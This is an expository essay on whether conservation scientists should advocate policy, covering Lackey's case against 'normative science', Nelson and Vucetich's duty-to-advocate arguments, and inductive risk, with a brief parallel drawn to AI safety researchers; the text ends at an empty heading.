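# Advocacy and objectivity in conservation science, and what the dispute implies for AI safety researchers

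## What conservation scientists disagree about

Conservation biology is the study of how species and ecosystems decline and how people can keep them from disappearing. In *What is Conservation Biology?*, one of the founding statements of the discipline, Soulé (1985) wrote that the field's goal is to provide principles and tools for preserving biological diversity. Conservation biologists therefore share a purpose, unlike geologists, who can study rocks without agreeing on what should happen to them.

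Conservation scientists have argued for decades about whether that purpose entitles them to recommend policy. Policy advocacy here means public support for a particular policy or class of policies, as when a biologist signs a letter in favour of a ban on logging old forest. Activism is narrower and more confrontational. It means direct public action, such as joining a march or committing civil disobedience by sitting down in front of the logging trucks.

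Conservation biology's purpose raises the question of advocacy partly because of timing. Soulé called the field a "crisis discipline", whose members must act before they know all the facts, and said it relates to ecology as surgery does to physiology. His example was western New Guinea, where the Indonesian government set up national parks because logging and resettlement were fast and irreversible. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas that advisers recommended, though both seemed likely to hold species found nowhere else. Later surveys confirmed that they did. The government fixed the park boundaries in 1981, and by the time Soulé wrote, development had made all but minor changes to them impossible.

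Advice of that kind depends on values as well as biology. Someone who would rather have the timber revenue can accept every claim about rare species and still reject the park. Soulé himself listed local peoples, the local economy and lost logging profits among the things a park's planners should consider. He also likened conservation biology to cancer biology, another science with a goal. The comparison is imperfect because preserving a given forest lacks the nearly universal support that curing cancer has.

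The dispute runs together three questions:

- Do values enter conservation research?
- Should scientists recommend policy?
- Does a scientist who recommends policy lose people's trust?

*Beyond advocacy* (Garrard and colleagues, 2016) lists as misconceptions the beliefs that science is value-free and so incompatible with advocacy, that advocacy lies beyond the scope of science, and that advocacy harms scientific credibility. People often hold these three beliefs together, but none of them entails the others. In *Values, Advocacy and Conservation Biology*, the philosopher Jay Odenbaugh (2003) agrees that the field is full of ethical values but denies that a duty to advocate them follows, because the values might be mistaken or the advocacy might do unacceptable damage to the public image of biology. He does conclude that conservation biologists should advocate, but he needs further premises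 to get there. *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists* (Nelson and Vucetich, 2009) rejects the inference from "science involves values" and "advocacy involves values" to "science is advocacy", comparing it to concluding that bats lay eggs because bats and birds both fly. A person can also think that advocacy somewhat reduces trust in scientists and still consider it worthwhile.

### Facts and values

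Observation can count for or against factual claims about how things are, but it cannot by itself settle value claims about what is good or what people ought to do. Soulé's list of the field's ethical commitments opens with "Diversity of organisms is good", and he remarked that nobody can test or prove such a statement. He added that even if ecologists showed that losing species turns land to desert, it would not follow logically that the desert is bad.

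A policy recommendation needs both a factual claim and a value claim. Scott, Rachlow and colleagues (2007) give two useful examples in *Policy Advocacy in Science*. The first is that managers need to keep exotic species out of nature reserves. The second is that *if* the aim is to minimise the effects of exotic species on a reserve, managers should concentrate on stopping them at the boundary. A reader who does not mind exotic species can accept the second but must reject the first, because the first assumes the aim.

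Values also enter earlier, in the research itself. Biologists use population viability analysis, a family of mathematical models, to estimate how likely a population is to die out and how large it must be to survive. Odenbaugh pointed out that they can't calculate a minimum viable population without first deciding how much of the population should persist (90% or 95%, for example) and for how long (100 years or 1,000). Soulé's article, for instance, includes a graph of the population sizes that captive breeders need to keep 90% of a species' original genetic variation for 200 years. Biologists can derive the curves from genetics, but they have to choose the 90% and the 200 years themselves.

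Odenbaugh borrowed a distinction between constitutive and contextual values from the philosopher Helen Longino. Constitutive values, such as accuracy and simplicity, make an inquiry scientific. Contextual values, such as a love of wild places, come from the scientist's own life or the surrounding society. Philosophers rarely dispute that science has constitutive values, so saying that science is value-laden, without specifying which values, proves little about advocacy.

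Nelson and Vucetich went further and argued that facts and values often can't be separated in conservation, because terms like "endangered species" and "sustainable harvest" involve both. They are right about the terms. Biologists can estimate the risk that a species will die out, but how much risk makes it "endangered" is partly a judgment about how much risk people should tolerate. Other questions are still purely factual, such as whether a given butterfly species still lives in a given meadow.

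### Objectivity, neutrality and credibility

The case of the Carson wandering skipper, a butterfly, helps to separate three words that the literature often treats as synonyms. As of 1998, collectors had found the butterfly at only two sites in Nevada. One had become a shopping mall, and the other lay in the path of a planned freeway bypass. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service required the state's transportation department to deal with the problem before building the bypass. In *Conservation Biology and Four Types of Advocacy*, Brussard and Tull (2007) reported that they monitored the site for two years and found that the butterfly had already disappeared from it, for reasons unrelated to the planned road. Wider searches located two other populations, about 50 and 70 miles away.

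Objectivity means conducting research so that the findings do not depend on what the researcher wants to be true. Brussard and Tull wanted to save the butterfly, but they reported their main finding at the bypass site even though it was about the least helpful one possible for anyone hoping to use the butterfly to oppose the road. Objectivity in this sense concerns how people carry out and report a study, not why they chose it. A conservation textbook from Open Education Alberta makes the same point with medicine: researchers who look for the best way to prevent heart disease call less heart disease a good result, not merely a change, and nobody thinks this makes their data worse.

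Neutrality means taking no side on what should be done, and the two biologists were not neutral. Negotiating on behalf of the Fish and Wildlife Service, they argued that federal highway money should help conserve the skipper even though the planned freeway had not harmed it. They took care to separate that opinion from what they knew (the bypass population was gone, two others survived) and from what they only thought they knew (the surviving populations would probably die out without active management). So a scientist can be objective without being neutral. A researcher could also have been neutral about the road but not objective, for example by miscounting butterflies to please an employer.

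To be credible is to be believed by someone. The negotiation produced $200,000 of federal highway funds for conservation, which Brussard and Tull attributed to their clear separation of data, conjecture and opinion. They may be right, but this is their own interpretation of a single case, and the department also faced a regulator that could block its bypass.

Much of the dispute over credibility comes from not specifying whose trust is at stake. Nelson and Vucetich used "scientific credibility" to mean trust among scientists, arguing that only scientists have the training to judge, say, whether a sample is large enough. They doubted that any colleague distrusted Vucetich's technical paper on wolf predation because he and Nelson had also argued for a particular interpretation of the U.S. Endangered Species Act. Scott and colleagues worried about whether "all sides" of a policy dispute, and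 the officials who must decide it, would believe the research. Both groups could be right, since wolf biologists might keep trusting Vucetich while ranchers stopped.

### The dispute since 1915

Complaints that biologists were too quiet are older than conservation science. In 1914 the zoologist William Temple Hornaday complained that 90 percent of American zoologists stayed at their desks and did nothing for wildlife. When ecologists founded the Ecological Society of America in 1915, they already disagreed, according to Brussard and Tull, about whether it should campaign to preserve natural areas. The conflict lasted decades. In 1951 a faction from the society formed The Nature Conservancy to protect land, which in effect gave the campaigners their own organisation.

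Conservation biology inherited the disagreement but could not separate science from advocacy as neatly, because preservation was part of the field's stated purpose. In 1996 its leading journal, *Conservation Biology*, ran a series of essays on values and advocacy. Barry and Oelschlaeger (1996), in *A Science for Survival*, took the strongest position in favour of advocacy. They called conservation biology "inescapably normative", meaning that it involves judgments about what ought to be, and held that advocacy for preserving biodiversity is part of its scientific practice. They argued that biologists who stopped questioning the values behind their work would defeat their own purpose. They also warned that if the journal's editors steered the field towards an "objective, value-free" approach, they would narrow its attention to species, gene pools and ecosystems as objects of knowledge and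 give up on changing society.

C. Richard Tracy and Peter Brussard (who later wrote about the skipper) took the other side in *The Importance of Science in Conservation Biology*. They warned against any relaxation of scientific principles and argued that advocacy in scientific journals could move the field towards dogma. Two years earlier, however, they and Dennis Murphy had written that conservation biologists should aim for "unbiased experimental design and analysis" rather than value-free or value-neutral science. The two camps were therefore closer than their rhetoric suggested, since both accepted that values have a place in the field and disagreed about whether advocacy belongs in the scientific literature.

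The position of another contributor, E. D. McCoy, is harder to classify. He imagined a perfect world in which scientists would not care deeply about their hypotheses, but he also asked who could object to scientists making practical recommendations from their findings. He complained, with some justification, that people were using "advocacy" to mean very different things. Reed Noss, who also wrote for the series, returned to the subject in *Values Are a Good Thing in Conservation Biology* (2007). He saw no contradiction between doing objective science and arguing publicly for the diversity of life, provided that the biologist is willing to change opinions when the evidence is compelling.

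Four scientists at the Natal Parks Board in South Africa, whose jobs required them to advise the public, replied to Tracy and Brussard. In *An African Conservation Agency's Perspective on Advocacy*, Maddock, Benn and colleagues (1997) proposed that a paper's methods and results must show plainly how the authors got and analysed their data, while the discussion may include advocacy if it rests on the science presented. They argued that if journals ban advocacy, authors will express their views elsewhere, where no reviewer checks them. This is a good practical point, but it assumes that reviewers will notice a weak argument for a cause they share.

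The journal returned to the subject in 2007 with the papers by Noss, by Brussard and Tull, and by Scott and colleagues, and one by Robert Lackey, a scientist at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency. In *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy* (2007), Lackey warned of "normative science", which has an assumed and usually unstated policy preference built into it. Brussard now endorsed what he and Tull called professional advocacy. This looks like a change of position but may not be one, because they used the term for informing officials, managers and the public about matters within one's expertise, which is wider than policy advocacy as defined above. It included giving the heads of Nevada agencies reprints of a paper on vanishing pikas (small mountain mammals). Scott and colleagues answered that scientists can do this important work without advocating any policy, so the disagreement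 about the reprints, at least, seems to be mostly about the word "advocacy". In the same year, the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for scientists, including the "honest broker", who sets out options and leaves the choice to others. Chan (2008) used the distinction between facts and values to propose that conservation biologists should advocate a policy in their professional capacity only when the difference between the policies is not a difference of values.

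In a 2009 review, Nelson and Vucetich tried to settle the matter by writing out each argument as premises and a conclusion. They found every argument against advocacy flawed and concluded that scientists, as citizens first, have a duty to advocate. They define advocacy broadly enough to include assessing a policy, so a biologist who compares two recovery plans and recommends neither counts as an advocate. Their claim that advocacy is "nearly unavoidable" depends partly on this definition.

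The review did not settle the dispute. According to *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* (2015), which relies on a report in the journal *Science*, the editor of *Conservation Biology* lost her job in 2012 after trying to remove advocacy statements from research papers. The same year, *Conservation Biology* published *Conflation of values and science*, a reply to Noss and others by Wilhere, Maguire and colleagues (2012); three of its six authors had worked on Scott's 2007 paper. More recently, part of the dispute has shifted from advocacy itself to the conduct of research. In *The conundrum of agenda-driven science in conservation*, Peery, Jones and colleagues (2019) called advocacy by scientists essential but condemned "agenda-driven science", in which researchers deliberately break professional norms in producing or presenting results to get the outcome they want.

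Conservation scientists have long disagreed about whether advocacy makes people trust scientists less, and for years they argued from examples and survey results. Nelson and Vucetich named respected scientists, including E. O. Wilson, who had advocated without any apparent loss of trust, but a few eminent cases cannot show what happens to an ordinary researcher. From 2017, researchers turned to experiments that compared how people judge a scientist who recommends a policy with how they judge one who does not. Most of these experiments concern climate scientists, so they apply to conservation biologists only by analogy.

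AI safety researchers also have a protective goal, which is to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. When their findings seem to warrant a law or a limit on development, they too must choose between reporting the findings and recommending the policy.

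## The argument that advocacy corrupts science

Robert Lackey, a senior fisheries biologist who worked on the decline of salmon in the Pacific Northwest, set out the case against advocacy in his 2007 essay *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy*. He complained that many scientists in his field signed petitions to remove or keep particular dams for reasons that sounded scientific but were really policy preferences. He thought scientists had an obligation to contribute to policy, especially when the public paid for their research, and that publishing in scholarly journals was not enough. In his view, they should explain what each policy would probably do and correct people who misuse the science, but they should not say which policy to choose.

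Lackey used "normative science" to mean science that researchers develop, present or interpret based on an assumed, usually unstated, preference for a particular policy or class of policies. The preference can enter through what they measure, the words they use or the conclusions they draw. He counted all of this as policy advocacy, which he defined to include "covert, or inadvertent support" for a policy, so by his definition a biologist can be a stealth advocate without meaning to deceive anyone.

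Lackey acknowledged that science involves values. In a 2016 talk, reported by the website Maven's Notebook in *The use – and misuse – of science in water resource policy and management*, he said that choosing a research problem is a value judgment. He asked only that science be policy-neutral, with no built-in preference about what people should do.

His case contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that hidden preferences mislead people, that scientists lose their credibility when they advocate, and that scientists have no special right to decide questions of value.

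### How a preference gets into a finding

Lackey imagined a bird that lives only in a small area and whose population appears to be declining by 5% a year. The decline is a matter of fact, but whether anyone should reverse it is a policy question that counting more birds will not answer. He treated the salmon dams the same way. Biologists can estimate what removing a dam would do for the fish, but the dam may also provide flood protection, irrigation and electricity, as Lackey noted in a shorter piece for the Oregon State University magazine *Terra*. Even if keeping the dam would be catastrophic for the salmon, that would be one consideration among several.

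Word choice is the simplest way for a preference to enter scientific work. Clear-cutting a forest makes it worse for spotted owls and red tree voles and better for white-crowned sparrows and black-tailed deer. A biologist who calls the result "degraded" or "improved" is therefore favoring one group of species over the other. Lackey recommended words such as "change", "increase" and "decrease" instead. In the 2016 talk he asked his audience to imagine that no scientist disputed any part of a report on a proposed dam. Its writers could still describe the same findings as ecosystem "degradation" or "improvement", where Lackey would have them write "alteration".

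Researchers' preferences can also enter their science through what they decide to count. Lackey often saw colleagues calculate biological diversity from native species alone. A lake that loses two native fish species and gains four introduced ones becomes less diverse by that measure, but more diverse if all fish species are counted. He thought biology gives no reason to prefer native or introduced species, though he did not consider them interchangeable. Except in truly basic research, he regarded the choice of what to count as a policy choice, which scientists should not make on their own.

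Lackey's main example was the metaphor of ecosystem health. Almost everyone agrees that a healthy person is better off than a sick one, and a sick person consults a doctor. Calling an ecosystem sick therefore suggests both that something is wrong with it and that an expert should say what. But people do not agree in the same way about which state of an ecosystem is better. Lackey described a malarial swamp that farmers turn into a rice paddy. Either could count as healthy, depending on what someone wants from the land. Scientists who use the past as a benchmark have to choose between the ecosystem as it was a thousand years ago, just before 1492 or last week. They can work out the consequences of each choice, but they cannot determine from their data which benchmark to adopt.

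### Whether hidden preferences mislead

This is the best supported of Lackey's claims, because readers cannot allow for a preference they do not know about. But his rule about words is too strict. A reader of the *Terra* piece objected that a huge clear-cut above a salmon stream would, as a matter of fact, degrade the conditions salmon need for spawning. The objection is sound, because "degraded as salmon habitat" specifies the standard that "degraded" alone leaves out, and even someone who dislikes salmon can agree with it.

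Lackey had anticipated a similar defence, that authors may use such words if they define them carefully. He asked why they would choose them at all, unless to suggest that one condition is preferable. One innocent reason is convenience, since "degraded salmon habitat" is shorter than a list of changes in silt, shade and water temperature. But a newspaper or a legislator's aide can easily drop the definition. Another of the magazine's readers made roughly this point, saying that the word may cause no trouble among freshwater biologists but could once it reaches public policy.

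Lackey's evidence that normative science is frequent was his own experience. Barker and Fraser (2023), in *Misrelating values and empirical matters in conservation*, looked more systematically at how influential papers get from data to recommendations. One of their examples is a 2003 paper by Mittermeier and colleagues, who found that five wilderness areas held significantly more biodiversity than 19 others. Barker and Fraser take the paper to imply that conservation should focus significantly more on the five. That conclusion needs a further premise, roughly that areas with more biodiversity deserve more effort. Someone who values wilderness for its emptiness could accept every species count and still reject it. Barker and Fraser chose their papers by hand, as clear illustrations, and declined to estimate how common the problem is. (Researchers have since tried to count advocacy in journals,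 with results that a later section reports.)

Lackey's remedy was for scientists to take the preference out, whereas Barker and Fraser want them to state the missing premise and argue for it. Pelley (2014), in *Science and Policy*, reported similar advice from a dispute over how the European Commission should regulate chemicals that disrupt hormones. One group of commentators urged researchers to declare their interests and values as the best way to promote objectivity. Reed Noss, whose essay *Values Are a Good Thing in Conservation Biology* appeared in the same issue as Lackey's, suggested a formula: to reach policy goals a and b, we recommend option c. Noss called this advocacy because it recommends something, but it states the goals openly, so an official who rejects goal a knows to ignore the advice.

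In *The How-Much-Is-Enough Myth*, George Wilhere (2008), a biologist at Washington State's wildlife department, extended Lackey's argument to values that are harder to declare because they take the form of numbers inside models. He wrote about studies that conclude that a third of Florida needs conserving, or that a species of grouse needs 250,000 hectares. Like estimates of a minimum viable population, these answers depend on a target that the researchers choose. No amount of habitat can guarantee survival, so the target depends on how much risk of extinction someone is willing to accept. Wilhere quoted one team, which included Noss, as saying they used the targets they "felt comfortable with". He gave them credit for admitting it, since many other teams had not.

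Raising the target probability of survival by one percentage point can be expensive. Wilhere cited economists who estimated that raising the northern spotted owl's chance of surviving 150 years from 90% to 91% would cost $1.4 billion, while raising it from 94% to 95% would cost $3.8 billion. Conservation biologists usually set the target at 90% or 95%. When another researcher asked about 1,250 college students to choose a target, nearly all of them also chose 90% or 95%. This agreement did little to reassure Wilhere, because neither the biologists nor the students had to pay.

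He called this a much more egregious form of stealth advocacy than value-laden words. A word like "degraded" may tilt a reader towards a policy, but a target largely determines how much land the study will say is necessary. He recommended that scientists:

- report results for a range of targets, including some that make conservation biologists uncomfortable;
- work with economists to show what each level of risk would cost;
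- favour no target within the published assessment, and do any advocacy somewhere else.

In a 2012 editorial, *Bolder Thinking for Conservation*, Noss and his colleagues pointed out that people tend to see ambitious targets as radical and modest ones as objective, although experts cannot set either without drawing on their personal values. An expert who cares most about nature might protect too much, but they thought bias towards human interests was the more common problem. Wilhere and colleagues replied later that year, accusing them in the title of conflating values and science. Noss's group was right that a low target is no more neutral than a high one, so officials cannot present the 17% of land that governments agreed to protect at Nagoya in 2010 as value-free. But if every target depends on values, that is a reason for experts to publish results for several, as Wilhere had advised,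 rather than pick one.

None of this shows that open advocacy corrupts research. A biologist who writes a newspaper article in favour of removing a dam has made that preference public, while a colleague who never signs a petition may still build a preference into the research by counting only native fish. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* (2025), a study of climate scientists rather than conservation scientists, argues that advocacy does not by itself show that political values have biased someone's research. Lackey was inconsistent about advocacy. Early in the essay he called it inappropriate for scientists to advocate their policy preferences, but at the end he told those who choose to do so to make clear that they have stepped out of the scientific role. His evidence about hidden preferences supports this later advice better than the earlier prohibition.

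### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

To rule out open advocacy as well, Lackey needed to show that it does some other damage. He argued that once policy preferences become established in science, it is hard to see how science can stay credible in the long run. He asked whether outsiders would accept a scientific society's papers as policy-neutral when the society has official positions on policy.

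In the 2016 talk he cited a national survey in which four in ten Americans said they had little or no trust in what scientists say about the environment. He blamed normative science for much of this distrust, but the survey does not show what caused it. His other examples make his explanation less likely. He said that scepticism was greatest about genetically modified organisms and also extended to childhood vaccines and fluoride in drinking water. Scientists' hidden preferences about ecosystems are unlikely to be why people doubt the safety of vaccines.

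Nelson and Vucetich gave the credibility argument its most careful examination. They found that every argument they had collected against advocacy shared one form:

1. Scientists owe society their work as scientists.
2. Advocacy interferes with that work, or with science itself.
3. So scientists should not advocate.

They then replaced the second premise with each specific version they could find. In one version, scientists should not advocate because some of their colleagues do so in dubious ways. Nelson and Vucetich answered that, by the same reasoning, nobody should do research because some researchers cheat. In another, advocacy unavoidably harms the credibility of the scientist or of science as a whole. They cited E. O. Wilson, Stuart Pimm and Jane Lubchenco, all respected advocates, as counterexamples.

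Three such cases are enough to refute the claim that advocacy always does harm. The claim that it often does harm is about proportions, so testing it would require finding the advocates who lost trust as well as those who kept it.

Nelson and Vucetich also considered the weaker claim that advocacy poses a significant risk to a scientist's credibility, and they called that false too. Their argument depends on defining scientific credibility as trust among scientists. They wrote that scientists are obliged to trust colleagues' work if it is transparently honest, and almost always do. Linus Pauling, who promoted vitamin C as a cure-all, lost credibility because his claims were unwarranted. On their account, he would have kept it if he had advocated something sensible.

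Scientists may distrust a colleague's work even if it is honest and deserves trust. A 2005 paper questioned whether the Preble's jumping mouse deserved protection under the U.S. Endangered Species Act, a decision that could affect the development of valuable property. According to Scott and colleagues, the controversy that followed was partly about perceived policy advocacy in the paper. One published reply was titled "Advocacy dressed up as science". The critics may also have had good objections to the data, but the episode suggests that scientists sometimes become suspicious of a colleague who appears to favor a policy. It also shows that the suspicion can fall on people who want less protection for a species, as Lackey had said.

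The larger weakness is that Lackey was worried less about other scientists than about officials and the public. He wanted them to use scientific information, which they will not do if they disbelieve the people who provide it. Nelson and Vucetich classed that kind of distrust as a loss of reputation or effectiveness, but classifying it that way does not reduce the problem. Writers in this literature often have different concerns in mind when they discuss credibility. *Credibility and advocacy in conservation science* analyzed how authors use the word and found that those who took it to mean trustworthiness were most concerned about risks to their own credibility, while those who took it to mean expertise also discussed risks to ecological sustainability.

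On reputation, Nelson and Vucetich cited surveys in which most of the attentive public agreed that scientists should work closely with managers to integrate research results into decisions. Lackey could have agreed, since a scientist can work closely with a manager without ever recommending a policy. Nelson and Vucetich also argued that the risk of unfair punishment excuses nobody from doing the right thing. That may settle whether scientists are to blame if their advocacy leads to distrust. But a biologist who speaks up to save a species also has reason to care whether speaking up will work, regardless of who is at fault if it doesn't.

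In the end they restated the argument against advocacy as a comparison of harms and benefits. Scientists have unusual skills that are valuable in making policy, so an opponent of advocacy must show that the damage to science outweighs what society would gain. They were right that nobody had shown this, but nobody had measured the damage well enough to show the opposite either. Researchers later ran experiments. In one, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*, most of 1,235 Americans did not rate a fictitious climate scientist as less credible for advocating specific policies.

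Nelson and Vucetich gave less space to practical objections, such as that advocacy might offend an agency that funds a scientist's research or take time away from that research. They thought these objections might justify caution about a particular campaign but not a general exemption from advocacy, because if lack of time could excuse a scientist from any duty, it could also excuse neglecting a spouse or a child. The comparison is a little unfair to a junior biologist funded only by the agency that runs the dams. They noted that the literature seldom states such worries openly, although they seem to be real reasons why people oppose advocacy or are wary of it.

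### Whether scientists have a special right to decide values

Lackey told scientists who advocate that their values count for no more and no less than anyone else's. This is hard to dispute. Someone who has studied salmon for 30 years knows far more than a farmer about how a dam affects the fish, but that expertise does not determine how many salmon an irrigated farm is worth.

In his 2016 talk, Lackey discussed Cape Wind, a plan for a large wind farm off Nantucket in Massachusetts, which shows how much of a dispute can be about such trade-offs. Climate campaigners supported the project, while wealthy residents objected to how it would look, bird groups to the turbines, and fishing crews to the underwater structures that would catch their nets. The project collapsed after 12 years and many millions of dollars. Nearly every party had brought its own science, and Lackey doubted that more or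 better science would have settled the matter. In his 2007 essay, he advised scientists to urge decision-makers to argue openly about values instead of fighting over data as a proxy for them.

But if scientists' values count for as much as anyone else's, and no more, then scientists may presumably voice them as other people do. Those who want scientists to refrain from advocacy have therefore tended to appeal to the nature of science, arguing that it is objective while policy is not, that it is neutral, or that it supplies facts rather than advice. Nelson and Vucetich collected these arguments too and rejected them all.

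Nelson and Vucetich replied that neutrality suits only some questions. People can be neutral about a friend's taste in ice cream, but being neutral about child abuse is unethical, and they thought many environmental questions resemble the second case. They also argued that a scientist who abstains in effect supports whoever already has the most power. The comparison with child abuse assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has a respectable interest in abusing children, while farmers and electricity users do have a respectable interest in dams. Nelson and Vucetich conceded that their view might be too extreme, but argued that scientists should still discuss whether a policy is grossly wrong. Lackey's ideal scientist also abstains from very little. She tells the governor and the newspapers that the salmon run will probably die out if the dam stays, and leaves out only the recommendation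 to remove it.

Nelson and Vucetich's account of impartiality is more persuasive. A judge should be impartial between the two sides of a case but not about justice, and still has to rule. They thought that scientists can likewise take a position on policy and remain impartial, provided they would change it if shown a mistake in their analysis. But a judge has laws to apply, and a biologist only sometimes does. If a statute requires an agency to prevent a species from dying out, the biologist can say which option would do so without deciding whether the species is worth the cost. Where no law or policy sets the goal, the biologist has to choose one, and training in biology does not help with that.

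Noss distrusted handing over an analysis and letting officials choose, because that assumes officials understand the science and will act honestly in the public interest. He thought that a public recommendation by credible scientists would make the right course of action more likely. This argument is about consequences and doesn't depend on scientists having better values than other people. But if the recommendation works, it is because officials or voters give it extra weight, and some of that weight may rest on the mistaken belief that science alone produced it. Scientists can reduce that risk by stating the goal along with the advice, as Noss does in his own formula.

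Conservation scientists sometimes complain that medicine escapes this kind of scrutiny. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges of the twenty-first century?* (2024) asks why nobody panics when medical experts share policy goals on public health. As with Soulé's comparison to cancer biology, the main difference is that people largely share medicine's goal. When people disagree about a health policy, such as adding fluoride to drinking water, medical scientists face distrust too.

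Nelson and Vucetich also argued that scientists, because they are citizens, have a duty to advocate, a claim that needs separate treatment.

### Inductive risk

All three of Lackey's claims assume that scientists can produce policy-neutral findings if they are careful enough. The hardest objection to that assumption comes from philosophers of science and concerns inductive risk, the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science, not only when they choose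 what to study.

Even the bird population that Lackey uses to illustrate a plain fact involves a judgment. He first says the population "appears to be declining" by 5% a year, and a few sentences later that it "is declining". Dropping "appears to be" requires deciding that the counts are good enough.

An invented example shows how a value enters at that point. Suppose that officials must decide whether to protect the bird's habitat, and that failing to act on a real decline would be nine times as costly as acting on a false alarm. Call the cost of a false alarm 1 and the cost of a missed decline 9, and let *p* be the probability that the decline is real. If the officials act, their expected cost is 1 × (1 − *p*), because they lose something only if the alarm is false. If they do nothing, it is 9 × *p*. Acting is the better choice when

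9*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 0.1.

They should therefore act whenever the probability of a real decline is above 10%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. If the false alarm were nine times as bad as the missed decline, it would be 90%. The threshold changes only because people mind each mistake more or less, since the facts about the bird are the same in every case.

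Now suppose the surveys put the probability of a real decline at 30%, and a biologist reports a decline only when she is 95% sure of one. She writes that the surveys have not established a decline, and the officials do nothing. The expected loss from doing nothing is 2.7, compared with 0.7 from acting. She has recommended no policy and used none of the words Lackey objected to. But her 95% rule suits someone who minds false alarms far more than missed declines, and these officials have the opposite priorities.

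In practice, researchers more often use a significance test, which commonly lets them report a decline only if counts this low would turn up less than 5% of the time in a stable population. That 5% is not the probability that the decline is false, so it isn't directly comparable with the thresholds above. The test still limits false alarms but not missed declines, which can be common when a species is rare and the counts are few. Lee Foote, an academic at the University of Alberta, commented on Lackey's *Terra* piece and gave the choice of this cut-off as an example of a value judgment that scientists in every field have to make.

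The example is also relevant to the argument that scientists should keep quiet about policy until they are certain of the facts. Nelson and Vucetich replied that uncertainty about a scientific claim is different from uncertainty about the value of a policy. At 30%, the officials are far from sure that the bird is declining, but they can be quite sure that they should act, given how bad they think each mistake would be.

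An obvious answer is that the biologist should report the 30% and leave the threshold to the officials. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this answer to Rudner in 1956, arguing that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. It fits well with the position of Lackey, who wrote in *Terra* that the public and decision-makers need "facts and probabilities" from scientists, and who wanted scientists to estimate each policy's chance of achieving its stated goal. It solves the problem in the invented case, because the officials compare the 30% with their own 10% threshold and protect the habitat.

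Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that to report a probability of 30% is to accept the claim that the evidence supports that figure, so the scientist must still decide whether the support is good enough. Heather Douglas gave a concrete example in a 2000 paper on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. On three occasions between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, and counted different numbers of tumours. They had to decide how to classify borderline slides before anyone calculated a probability. Calling those slides cancerous made it more likely that regulators would be too strict, while calling them harmless made it more likely that regulators would be too lax.

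The biologist counting birds has to make similar choices, such as whether a distant bird belongs to the rare species or a common one that looks like it, whether to discard a survey done in fog, and which statistical model to fit. Each choice may raise or lower the 30% figure, and she cannot ask the officials about every one.

She can, however, repeat the analysis with different choices and report how much the answer changes. If the probability stays between 20% and 45%, her choices made no difference to officials whose threshold is 10%. If it ranges from 5% to 30%, her choices did matter, and the officials need to know that. This applies Wilhere's advice about targets to the earlier stages of a study. It cannot remove every value judgment, because she still decides which alternatives to try, so policy neutrality is a matter of degree. Scientists can still aim for Lackey's standard, but they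 cannot separate "is" from "ought" as sharply as he does.

In Douglas's view, researchers may use their values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. A biologist is still being objective if she reports a possible decline on weaker evidence because missing one would be disastrous, but not if she leaves birds out of the count because she wants the dam gone.

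The biologist still has to decide whose estimate of the harm from each kind of error to use. Some philosophers think scientists may use their own values if they disclose them. Others say scientists should use the values of the public or its representatives, because the choice will affect policy and the public has a right to make it. The second view is closer to Lackey's belief that scientists' values deserve no extra weight. Under this view, the biologist would ask the officials how much worse a missed decline would be than a false alarm. If they disagreed or preferred not to answer, she would have to choose a figure herself and state it in the report.

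## The argument that scientists have a duty to advocate

If every argument against advocacy failed, it would follow only that scientists may advocate. Nelson and Vucetich wanted to show that they should, and offered what they called the Citizenship Argument. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Scientists have some obligation to serve society as scientists.
2. Advocacy conflicts in some way with some aspect of science.
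3. Advocacy is a valuable and intellectually challenging activity.
4. Scientists have a moral obligation to be good citizens.
5. Because advocacy is valuable, good citizens have a moral obligation to advocate as well as they can.
6. So scientists have an obligation to advocate.
7. In practice, 1 and 2 seldom override this obligation.
8. So scientists, and science as a whole, should advocate.

The first two premises are concessions to people who think advocacy gets in the way of science. The duty follows from premises 3 to 5, and the harm to science matters only at step 7.

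Nelson and Vucetich considered premises 4 and 5 uncontroversial. In their view, all citizens must actively promote what they are justified in thinking right and oppose what they are justified in thinking wrong. Society excuses felons from some of a citizen's responsibilities, but it does not excuse lawyers, teachers or religious leaders, whose advocacy may also create ethical conflicts. Nelson and Vucetich found nothing about scientists that would justify an exemption. They thought the duty was stronger for scientists, who understand the relevant facts unusually well.

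To defend step 7, Nelson and Vucetich asked whether society needs another technical paper more than it needs scientists' help with policy. The answer is easy only because the question leaves out the loss of credibility that Lackey feared, which would do far more harm than leaving one paper unwritten. Step 7 therefore depends partly on evidence about whether advocacy reduces credibility, which they did not have.

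Another problem is that the premises concern citizens, while the conclusion also covers scientific societies, which are not citizens. A biologist could accept a personal duty to speak up and still want scientific societies to stay out of politics.

### The narrower argument from social harm

The chemist Sherwood Rowland campaigned against chlorofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, before he knew for certain what damage to the ozone layer would do. He thought the possible consequences were too severe for him to do nothing. Nelson and Vucetich reconstructed his reasoning as a second argument: great social harm could result if scientists keep quiet, all citizens must advocate against such harm as well as they can, and scientists are citizens, so they must advocate too.

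Nelson and Vucetich thought this argument was largely right but too limited, because it applies only when a scientist believes that great harm is possible. That limit also makes the argument easier to accept, since many people who doubt that citizens must campaign for everything they think good would agree that someone who sees a serious danger must warn others.

The weak point is the word "could", since almost any silence could lead to great harm. The argument needs some estimate of how likely the harm is and how much preventing it would hurt other people. A logging ban that saves a species may also close a town's only sawmill. The duty also may not extend to recommending a policy. A scientist who tells everyone that a gas is destroying the ozone layer has warned them of the danger, even if she leaves others to decide between a ban and a tax.

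### What Nelson and Vucetich ask of advocates

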